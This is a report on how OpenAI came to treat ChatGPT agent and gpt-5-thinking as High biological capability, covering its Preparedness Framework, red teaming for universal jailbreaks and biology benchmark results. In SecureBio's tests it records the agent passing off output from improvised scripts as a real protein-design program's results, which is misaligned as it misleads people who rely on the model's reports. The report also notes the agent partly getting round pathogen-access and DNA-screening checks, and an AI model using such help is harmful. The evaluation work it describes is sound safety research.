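# OpenAI's first High biological capability designations: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

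## The two decisions and the background they need

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, both under the safeguards that its own rules require for models able to help novices make biological weapons. Those rules are set out in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding which safeguards a release needs. Under this policy, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, and then gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model inside GPT-5, as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. That level covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

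In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the document published with the model to report its safety tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "to take a precautionary approach". The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats this sentence word for word.

Press coverage tended to omit the caveat. A day after the July launch, Fortune (2025) described ChatGPT agent as the first product that OpenAI had "classified" as having a high capability for biorisk. It was the first, but "classified" is a little too strong. OpenAI "treated" the model "as High", meaning that it gave the model the safeguards of a High model without finding that it had crossed the threshold.

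The decisions still marked a change in how OpenAI argued that a release was safe. As late as April 2025, the company's position was that its most advanced models could not do severe damage in areas such as biology even without safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, it argued instead that its safeguards were good enough, a claim that needs a different kind of evidence.

### The two products

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same model family as o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in the spring. It combines two earlier products. Deep research carries out long, multi-step searches and writes up the results, and Operator uses websites by clicking and typing in a remote visual browser. OpenAI added a terminal, where the model can run code, analyse data and produce slides or spreadsheets, and connectors that let it read a user's own files, such as those on Google Drive.

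OpenAI restricted the agent fairly tightly at launch. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, mostly official ones. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory and trained the agent to ask the user before buying something or sending an email. It introduced these limits mainly to guard against mistakes and prompt injection, rather than biological risks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that the agent obeys them.

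GPT-5 is a system of several models. A fast model answers most questions, and a reasoning model answers the harder ones. A router picks between them for each query based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over.

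The two main models are gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking by reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before it answers. When OpenAI announced the August decision, it named only gpt-5-thinking. This matters because the router usually chooses which model a person talks to in ChatGPT.

### How a test result becomes a decision

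The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other criteria, it can measure the capability and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm that nobody could have caused in the same way without frontier AI.

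OpenAI treated the two launches as High only in biology. It found ChatGPT agent comparable to o3 in cybersecurity, and so below the High threshold, and reached the same conclusion about the GPT-5 models. The agent showed no gain over earlier models in AI self-improvement, while gpt-5-thinking showed a modest gain that fell short of High.

Each tracked category has two levels:

- **High** capabilities significantly increase a risk that already exists. OpenAI may deploy a High model only once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls in place while it develops the model.
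- **Critical** capabilities open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology this means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole process of making a regulated or novel one without human intervention. Safeguards must then exist during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. As it had not yet specified safeguards of that standard, the company committed itself to halting further development if a model got there.

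The framework puts no number on "sufficiently". An internal body judges it launch by launch.

Both levels describe what a model could do without safeguards. To measure that, OpenAI runs the capability tests on a helpful-only model, a version it has trained not to refuse requests. It tests the safeguards separately through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. In biology, red teamers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden questions. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects that anyone building a weapon would have to return to the model repeatedly over weeks or months. A trick that works on a single question would probably not help such a person much.

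On paper, a model reaches release by this route:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests before deployment. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company has set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews that report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
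3. Where a model needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report. It sets out the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the company's board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

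The SAG is advisory. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and OpenAI states in the framework that the group has no power to "filibuster". In this chain, only the board can overrule the chief executive.

ChatGPT agent went through a version of these steps. The SAG recommended treating the release as High and later, after receiving an internal Safeguards Report, found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risks. The outcomes listed for the group in step 2 are that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, and "treat as High" is not among them. But OpenAI introduces the list with "these can include", so it is not meant to be complete. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before any formal determination. The July decision seems to extend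 this approach. OpenAI treated the model as High and released it without having determined whether it had crossed the threshold, on the ground that small gains over already strong predecessors could add up to a crossing.

### The run-up, February to July 2025

OpenAI had been saying for about five months that its models were close to a biology threshold. On 25 February 2025 it published the system card for deep research, the research tool that it later built into ChatGPT agent. The first version of the framework, which had four grades from Low to Critical, was still in force. The SAG rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological risk because it could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI also wrote that several of its biology evaluations showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known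 biological threats". Giving novices that help would have crossed the old framework's high-risk threshold, and OpenAI expected its models to cross it "in the near future".

The statement was about OpenAI's models in general. Besides making a forecast, the company said it was already putting more money and effort into safeguards and harder tests. It also urged others to prepare, for example by tightening physical security around the materials needed to make a weapon.

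OpenAI released the second version of the framework in April. The company dropped the Low and Medium grades, which it said had played no part in the practical work, and changed how it judges safeguards. Under the old rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safety measures, which the company had checked by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. OpenAI now called that approach "flawed". A model's refusal to answer a test question is little evidence of how it will respond when someone tries to get around the refusal. OpenAI replaced the approach with the Safeguards Report, which gives separate evidence for each safeguard.

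OpenAI made the change when it expected to need it soon. In the introduction to the new version, the company wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but warned that coming systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm".

The first models to go through the new process were o3 and o4-mini, also in April. OpenAI reported in their system card that the SAG had reviewed their results and determined that neither reached High in any of the three categories. This is consistent with the February warning, since a model can be close to the threshold without reaching it. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, and ChatGPT agent came from the same family. In five months, OpenAI thus went from "Medium, but on the cusp" to "not High" to "treat as High" on a single line of models, and in July it described the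 earlier ones as having been "already on the cusp" of High. That makes it hard to identify one moment, or one test score, at which the situation changed.

OpenAI gave its plainest public warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology and listed the measures it was preparing, including training models to withhold actionable detail and monitoring that blocks suspicious answers. It had already put early versions of these measures into current models such as o3, which it still placed below the threshold, partly to find faults in its systems and its human reviewers' work. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the plan. OpenAI also told customers that a High rating might mean a delayed release, a restricted set of users, or features switched off.

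In the post, OpenAI conceded that its capability assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. It was still investing in laboratory studies of how novices perform on harmless stand-in tasks, but it would not wait for the results. It said that waiting to see whether an attack occurred before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable.

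Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the High level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, though the company gave no date. He was concerned about what OpenAI calls novice uplift, the extra ability that a person without expert training gains from a model. He did not think models were about to invent unknown pathogens, and worried more about people replicating what experts already know how to do. He said the safeguards basically needed "near perfection", and that catching misuse 99% of the time or failing once in 100,000 cases would not be good enough.

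Some reporting overstated the warning. In the Fortune article *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*, Nolan (2025) wrote that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier". That tier is Critical, and OpenAI did not put any model there in the June post or in the two later decisions.

OpenAI announced in the same post that it would host a biodefense summit in July for selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations. The summit would cover dual-use risks, which arise when the same biological knowledge can serve both legitimate research and weapons, and how OpenAI's models could speed up work on defences. The company also wanted closer ties with the US government and its allies, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that it was looking to expand its work with the US national laboratories.

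Anthropic had already taken such a step in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model, as Nolan noted. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent, 29 days after the June post, and with gpt-5-thinking three weeks later.

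## What OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The danger OpenAI names is that terror attacks by non-state actors using known biological or chemical weapons would become significantly more likely and more frequent.

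A model is Critical under OpenAI's definition if it can either help an expert develop a novel biological threat or produce a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's example of a novel threat is something comparable to a new CDC Class A agent, a label it uses for agents that spread easily and kill a large share of those infected. It associates the Critical level with millions of deaths.

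Outside testers have since tested something close to the second part. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow a later OpenAI model could carry out on its own. The work used simulation and harmless stand-in organisms, so it is some way from a model running real equipment.

OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026, for cybersecurity rather than biology. *Path to Astra*, the OpenAI post announcing this, still applied the framework's thresholds. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the framework.

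### The terms of the High definition

OpenAI's definition of a novice assumes some scientific knowledge. Fortune wrote in June 2025 of people with "no scientific background", and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, of people with "little scientific background". Both phrases make the High threshold seem harder to reach than it is, because a model has to do much more to guide a complete layperson through laboratory work than to guide a biology undergraduate.

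OpenAI does not explain how basic a novice's background may be, or what it must be relevant to. When the company tested ChatGPT agent with novices, it used contractors trained in science and engineering subjects other than biology. When it summarised an expert review of the same model, it gave an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology as its example of an inexperienced user. It is therefore unclear whether the definition includes an engineer who has never grown a cell culture.

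"Counterfactual" refers to what the person could have done anyway with the search engines, textbooks, published papers and other tools that existed in 2021, before ChatGPT. Novice uplift therefore counts only what the model adds to those tools.

Because the baseline year is fixed, a model only slightly better than o3 can cross the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way in July. The uplift also doesn't shrink when a competitor releases an equally capable model. A separate clause about competitors can change the safeguards that a High model needs, but not whether the model is High. Under that clause, if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer.

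People disagree about how much a 2021 search engine could already do for a novice. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in July that the claim that models only repeat what search can find "may have been true in 2024" but was "definitely not true today", as Nolan reported. He also said the company worries about knowledge in particular because materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills.

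OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful". The rest of the sentence narrows it somewhat by requiring that the assistance enable novices to create the threat, which rules out help that only speeds up their reading. But enabling can mean raising the probability of success. If a novice's chance of succeeding rises from p₀ = 0.01% with 2021 tools to p₁ = 0.1% with the model, success becomes ten times as likely, yet 999 in 1,000 novices still fail. Whether that increase is meaningful depends on whether one looks at the ratio p₁/p₀, the difference p₁ − p₀, or the expected number of extra successes, N(p₁ − p₀), where N is the number of people who try. If 10,000 people try, the expected number of extra successes is nine.

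*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint, that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. OpenAI associates the level with more likely and more frequent attacks. That seems to be a reason to count extra successes, because such attacks are rare and a handful more would be a large increase.

"Create" should mean physically making something, since a correct written plan is not yet a threat. Read strictly, it excludes stealing, buying or releasing a finished agent. OpenAI's tests cover more than this, with long-form questions on five stages from the initial idea through acquisition and production to release. "Known" separates High from the first part of the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats. OpenAI does not list the known threats it means or say how dangerous one has to be.

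### Severe harm and the shorter wording in the system cards

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It writes that it deliberately set this bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its wider safety work covers many lesser harms.

OpenAI uses the phrase earlier, in its criteria for which capabilities to track, and not in its definition of High. It then set the High level by what novices could make, without reference to how many people would die.

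The system cards have a shorter version, in which the threshold is that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI has worded the threshold in at least four ways:

| Text | Who gets the help | Baseline | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
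| OpenAI, post of June 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | None | Creating a biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, system cards, summary | A novice | None | Creating severe biological harm |
| OpenAI, system cards, threat model | Novices | None | Acquiring or creating, and deploying, a known biological threat |

Taken literally, the framework and the summary in the cards set different thresholds. The summary is stricter about the outcome. A novice who has made a small amount of a dangerous agent has created a known threat, which meets the framework's wording, but would cause severe harm only by releasing it in a way that killed or gravely injured thousands. The summary is looser about the baseline because it leaves out the 2021 comparison, so even help that a search engine could have given might count.

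OpenAI probably meant the short version as a paraphrase, since it calls that version "our defined threshold", but the wording matters for its caveat. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had no definitive evidence of help towards severe harm even if it had quite good evidence that a novice could make a known agent, and making the agent is all that the framework requires.

### Chemical weapons and help for experts

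High and Critical apply to biology and chemistry as one category, but OpenAI decides the level mainly by testing biology. It explains in a footnote that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. It promises safeguards against both.

This is a reason to test biology first, but it is not evidence that a model's skill in biology tracks its skill in chemistry, and OpenAI does not claim that it does. The indicator would miss a model that was weak in biology but strong in chemistry. This mattered less for the two 2025 launches because the biological results were enough for OpenAI to treat the models as High across the category.

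High covers helping novices create known threats, and the first part of Critical covers helping experts create novel ones. Neither level covers helping an expert create a known threat, unless the model can do all of the work itself.

OpenAI filled this gap with its threat model for ChatGPT agent, which sets out two pathways by which the model might contribute to biological harm. The first, which OpenAI calls "the threshold of record", is helping novices to acquire or create known biological threats and deploy them. The second is "directly uplifting experts to create, modify, and deploy known biological threats". Outside experts raised the second pathway while helping to build the threat model, and OpenAI says it put safeguards against that pathway in place before launch. OpenAI listed both pathways again for GPT-5.

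The expert pathway widens what the safeguards must stop but doesn't change which models need them. Under the framework's text, a model that could help only experts, and only with known threats, would not be High, so OpenAI could release it without High safeguards.

### Three invented cases

If novices with access to a model score much higher than those without it on written questions about making a dangerous agent, but do no better at comparable laboratory work, the model should not count as High. The definition concerns creating a threat, and these novices are no closer to creating one. But the laboratory result could be wrong. If the study was small or covered only a few steps of the process, the written scores might reflect real help that the laboratory work missed. OpenAI would have to decide which result to believe, and the definition includes no rule for doing so.

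A different model saves a trained biologist several weeks of work on a known biological agent. It falls short of the High threshold on two counts, since the biologist is not a novice and could have finished the work without it. This help is a clear example of the expert pathway, so OpenAI's safeguards should still cover it.

The case is harder if the biologist trained in an unrelated field, such as ecology, and has no experience with pathogens. That person might well have only a "basic relevant" background. This matters in practice because the experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers moving from other disciplines, who already had laboratory experience and judgment.

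If most novices fail with a model but a few persistent ones use it to complete a known threat that they could not have made with 2021 tools, the model counts as High on the plain text. It has enabled novices to create a threat, and OpenAI sets no minimum share who must succeed. The text could also be read to mean that one or two flukes are not a "meaningful" capability, but the first reading better fits the threshold's purpose of preventing attacks, since an attack may need only a few successes.

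This last case is closest to what OpenAI's reviewers described. OpenAI says they concluded that the real threat comes when "a resourceful novice is willing to persist". ChatGPT agent still got details wrong, and they thought its errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars, at which point most people would give up.

### Why no benchmark score can settle the question

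OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether people who use a model can make something they could not have made otherwise. A benchmark measures how well the model answers a fixed set of questions. Concluding from a benchmark score that a model meets the threshold requires assuming that a novice knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer, can carry out the instructions by hand, and would not have found the same information in 2021. The score provides no evidence for any of these assumptions.

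OpenAI accepts much of this. It describes its automated tests as "proxies that approximate whether a capability threshold has been crossed" and bases the final determination on "holistic judgment" as well as scores.

Some of OpenAI's indicative thresholds are only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a novice. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, OpenAI had 12 scientists with PhDs answer the questions and used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the indicative threshold. A model might score higher than most of these experts and still be of little use to a novice who cannot tell which step of the procedure failed.

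Low scores are not conclusive either. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better prompting or tools may later draw more out of the same model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound. A developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative allowance for what better methods would bring out, but the review notes that OpenAI mentions no such buffer. Treating a model "on the cusp" as High partly serves as a buffer, though OpenAI has not said how wide the margin is.

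A randomised laboratory trial would give more direct evidence. Researchers would recruit people with a basic technical background and give half of them a helpful-only version of the model and the other half only the kind of tools that existed in 2021. Everyone would spend weeks on harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, and the researchers would compare how many in each group finished. OpenAI was investing in such studies in June 2025, but its own exercise with novices that summer was more limited, using written quizzes and a pre-release version of the product. OpenAI reported it as a test of the safeguards, so it could not show how much the model would help a novice without those safeguards.

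Even with a good trial, researchers would struggle to rule out success by a persistent few. If none of n participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If all 150 people given the model failed, for example, the rate could still be 2%. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, the lower of the two figures in the LessWrong review, researchers would need about 30,000 participants and no successes.

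## What the capability tests showed

ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking scored about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April, on most of the biology tests OpenAI published. All three models outscored typical PhD scientists on several sets of written questions about laboratory work. The agent did better than o3 mainly on tasks that involve finding and combining information from scattered papers, an ability that outside testers thought would be useful to an attacker.

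OpenAI ran five written tests itself. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested both models separately. For the agent only, OpenAI also invited specialists to examine the model by hand. Some judged how much it would help people of different skill levels, and others looked for signs of Critical capability.

### Questions on planning and tacit knowledge

OpenAI wrote the long-form biorisk questions and a detailed marking guide with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover the stages from the first idea to release. An earlier model, o1-preview, marked the answers. OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the guide where they differed. ChatGPT agent and o3, both with web browsing, scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI wrote that the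 helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking also seemed able to pull together relevant information at every stage.

These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. A score of 20% could be well above that of a novice with a search engine, or well below a specialist's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked OpenAI's earlier system card for o3 against a list of reporting criteria. The card at least partly met 8 of the 22 applicable criteria for the long-form questions, and 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

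Gryphon also helped OpenAI build a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory know-how that is seldom written down. To answer some of the questions, an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Others concern failures that only someone who had tried the procedure would recognise. OpenAI and Gryphon have not published the questions, so models should not have learned the answers from the web. The 80th-percentile PhD expert scored 63%, and the experts' consensus score was 80%. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. In August, o3 still had the highest score of the models.

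A model that outscores four in five PhD scientists on this test must know a lot of hard-to-find information. It is less clear how much of that information a novice lacks and needs. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong analysis of the same test as OpenAI applied it to o1-preview, objects that outsiders can't tell exactly how hard the questions are, because OpenAI and Gryphon shared no examples. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The multiple-choice format also helps the model, which only has to recognise the right answer, while someone whose experiment has failed has to come up with the possible causes.

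### Finding what went wrong in a failed experiment

OpenAI's other three tests are about troubleshooting. The model reads about a procedure that has gone wrong and has to work out why.

OpenAI tested virology with 350 questions from SecureBio, some with images. It describes the questions as fully held out, meaning they should not have appeared in the models' training data. In July, the model had to choose one answer from a list. The average human score was 40%, and every model scored higher, including GPT-4o, which was more than a year old. The helpful-only agent, with browsing, did no better than earlier models.

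In August the human baseline for these questions was lower, at 22.1%, because OpenAI had switched, on SecureBio's recommendation, to a harder format in which the model has to select every correct answer. It had also changed the comparison from an average human score to the median domain expert's score. All the models beat the new baseline too.

The format makes a large difference. Suppose a question lists five statements, three of them correct. In the old format, a blind guesser had at least a one-in-five chance, and someone sure of a single correct statement got the mark. In the new format, only one of 31 possible selections earns the mark, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time and knowing one of the three correct statements earns nothing. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied at 59% in the single-answer format. When SecureBio tested them in the new format, o1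 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The question sets also differed slightly, but the old test seems to have become too easy to separate the two models.

This weakens the July result for ChatGPT agent, since a tie on the old format may have hidden an improvement. But SecureBio's own tests of the agent found no gain on the hard questions, which suggests that the tie did not hide an improvement in virology.

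The second troubleshooting test comes from ProtocolQA, a set of questions by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question introduces a glaring error into a common published protocol, describes the resulting failure and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the multiple-choice questions as short-answer ones, which made them harder and more realistic, and gave them to 19 PhD scientists, each with more than a year of hands-on laboratory experience. The scientists' median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. Every model scored below both figures in July and August, and ChatGPT agent with browsing came closest. This is the only one of the five tests on which OpenAI reported that a typical expert beat every model.

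ProtocolQA relies on well-known procedures, so OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench around procedures that are not online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, and had to change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, based on subtle or realistic mistakes such as poor mixing technique, and other experts reviewed the result.

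OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. An experienced scientist at that level still missed nearly two-thirds of the questions, probably because the know-how tested is specific to particular laboratories, and a specialist in one method may never have encountered another. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking scored highest of its models, one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two answers on the 156 questions.

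OpenAI's confidence intervals do not fully account for how small these question sets are. OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's repeated attempts at the same questions, which captures variation between attempts but not variation from the choice of questions. OpenAI says this method can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions.

### How browsing contaminates the scores

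OpenAI uses most of these tests to find out whether a model can reason through a problem. A model with web access may instead find the answer online, for example in the paper that a question came from, and score highly without having the skill. OpenAI calls this contamination.

In April, OpenAI reported that the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, above the median expert's 42%. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove contaminated answers, and the score fell below 42%. Only the testing method had changed, but on a simple reading of the baseline, o3 went from better than a typical PhD scientist to worse.

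For the August tests, OpenAI said it removed a list of blocked websites from the model's search results. An automated classifier then checked the record of each run for signs of cheating, and staff reviewed every run it flagged. Where OpenAI knew or suspected that browsing had spoiled a test, it said so, and in some cases it reported results only for models without browsing.

Removing browsing from the tests altogether would be a mistake, because someone trying to misuse ChatGPT agent would be able to search too. But the agent can sometimes find the answer to a benchmark question in the question's source, which a person with a real failed experiment can't do. That person might well benefit if the agent found an obscure paper on a similar failure. The same browsing run can contain both kinds of search, and OpenAI's filters have to separate them.

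### SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent

Eight SecureBio staff tested the helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT website, on tasks where browsing should matter. They used small samples because they had to enter each question by hand. According to OpenAI, they judged the agent better overall than o3 at tasks that depended on gathering and analysing many sources, and roughly as capable at tasks that did not much depend on this. They thought this improvement brought some qualitatively new abilities that would particularly help someone with bad intentions.

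The clearest gain came on World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions that SecureBio built from the scenarios and experiments of highly experienced biologists. The questions test advanced knowledge on harmless topics. SecureBio chose ten that depend mainly on a thorough literature search, such as those whose answer appears in a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

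That comparison probably overstates the gain. SecureBio picked questions that o3 typically got wrong, so o3 was bound to score low. A different model of equal ability would be expected to do somewhat better on them because it would make different mistakes. The sample is also very small. If the agent had only o3's average 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. But the result fits what the testers saw elsewhere, and OpenAI had built the agent to do literature search.

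SecureBio found no such gain on its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical virology and is the basis for OpenAI's virology questions. The testers chose 15 hard questions, which o3 answered correctly at most three times in ten, and ten control questions that o3 always got right. Like o3, the agent answered the control questions correctly and failed the hard ones.

Two more SecureBio tests provide little evidence of the agent's full capabilities because its behaviour apparently changed during testing. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge for work with dangerous human pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory work in molecular and cell biology. Neither is public. SecureBio selected ten questions from each. The agent had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but it began answering after a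 single step of about 15 seconds and scored below o3.

SecureBio also gave the agent tasks to complete with software:

- **Designing DNA fragments.** The agent had to write code that divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory can join by a common method. It got a perfect score in nearly every run.
- **Acquiring a pathogen, on paper only.** The agent had to get round a well-established control on access to pathogens. It partly succeeded, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
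- **Using a protein-design program.** The agent could not install or run the program. It wrote substitute scripts and then presented their output as the program's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

Two virologists at SecureBio, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with highly dangerous human viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. A user could also ask for background, experimental design and practical advice in one request, which earlier models had handled less well. SecureBio's testers judged the agent generally more accurate than o3 at identifying the most practical ways of causing harm.

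### SecureBio's tests of gpt-5-thinking

SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking more systematically, running each test ten times through OpenAI's programming interface. The table gives OpenAI's published average scores, in percent.

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 42.0 | 37.7 | – | 22.6 |
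| The same test, text-only questions | 46.0 | 44.8 | 40.6 | 40.4 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 46.0 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 41.1 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.3 | – |

On the three tests with a human score, gpt-5-thinking scored about 1.5 to 1.8 times as high as the experts. Each expert answered only a subset of questions chosen to suit their field, so if anything the comparison favors the experts.

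Other developers' models could do this as well. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 51.4% on the human pathogen test and 51.7% on the molecular biology one. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even a model that scored no better than other open-source ones was roughly level with experts on the virology and human pathogen tests. A score above the expert baseline therefore doesn't show that a model is unusually dangerous.

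OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking scored close to o3, which seems to reflect a real plateau in this kind of knowledge rather than a lack of hard questions in the tests. Scores of around 50% left plenty of room for improvement, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that a later OpenAI model beat every earlier one on three of the four knowledge tests.

In SecureBio's tests with software tools, the ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt, so the scores here are for the helpful-only version. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.975 on DNA fragment design, against 1.000 for helpful-only o3. In a harder version that also required getting past the checks DNA-synthesis companies run on customers' orders, it scored 0.579 against o3's 0.493. On writing instructions for a laboratory robot, it scored 0.15, below the 0.22 that both o3 and the human experts scored. The two models nearly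 tied on a longer virology design exercise, at 0.825 and 0.830.

SecureBio later published the three shorter tasks and their human baselines in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). The participants were biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished. On average they scored 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the screening task and 0.20 on the robot task.

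Some of the gap between models and experts comes from programming. Experts made mistakes in both biology and code, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that the models outpaced them most consistently in coding. SecureBio considers the screening task the more relevant measure for biosecurity. That task has no published method to copy, and the human experts were most competitive on it. Gpt-5-thinking also had its clearest lead over o3 on the screening task.

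### What the invited specialists found

OpenAI asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each testing the helpful-only ChatGPT agent on potentially dangerous tasks from their own fields. They then filled in a survey on how well the agent had done, how it compared with other models and resources, and how much they thought it would help people with different levels of expertise.

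The average success rating was about 7.7 out of 10. OpenAI reports that the agent performed as well as a subject-matter expert on tasks such as retrieving protocols, troubleshooting and answering specialist questions. It did worse when it had to act, for instance by operating biological design software. It gave incomplete responses and ran into technical faults. The experts thought it could do days of research in minutes.

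They were more cautious about inexperienced users, who would still need practical skills and the judgement to catch the agent's serious errors. A rating of 7.7 is compatible with those errors because the experts were judging individual tasks and knew enough to discard a bad answer. A novice would need a long series of tasks to go right. If ten steps each succeeded independently with a probability of 0.77, all ten would succeed only about 7% of the time. In practice, people can retry a failed step, but only if they realise that it has failed.

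These are expert opinions after 21 to 35 hours of use in total. No comparison group worked without the agent, so the survey measures how much the experts expected it to help.

To test for the Critical level, OpenAI engaged Signature Science, an organisation that specialises in life-science work for national security. Its biosecurity and chemistry experts wrote scenarios to test whether the agent, without safeguards, could help create a new kind of biological threat. They rated none of the resulting conversations Critical under OpenAI's risk thresholds. The agent was good at summarising published work on modifying and creating threats, but the experts found no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous.

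OpenAI listed no equivalent exercise among its biological tests of gpt-5-thinking. SecureBio found the helpful-only version broadly similar to o3 in manual testing, which included asking the models directly for genetic sequences that could be useful to a malicious actor.

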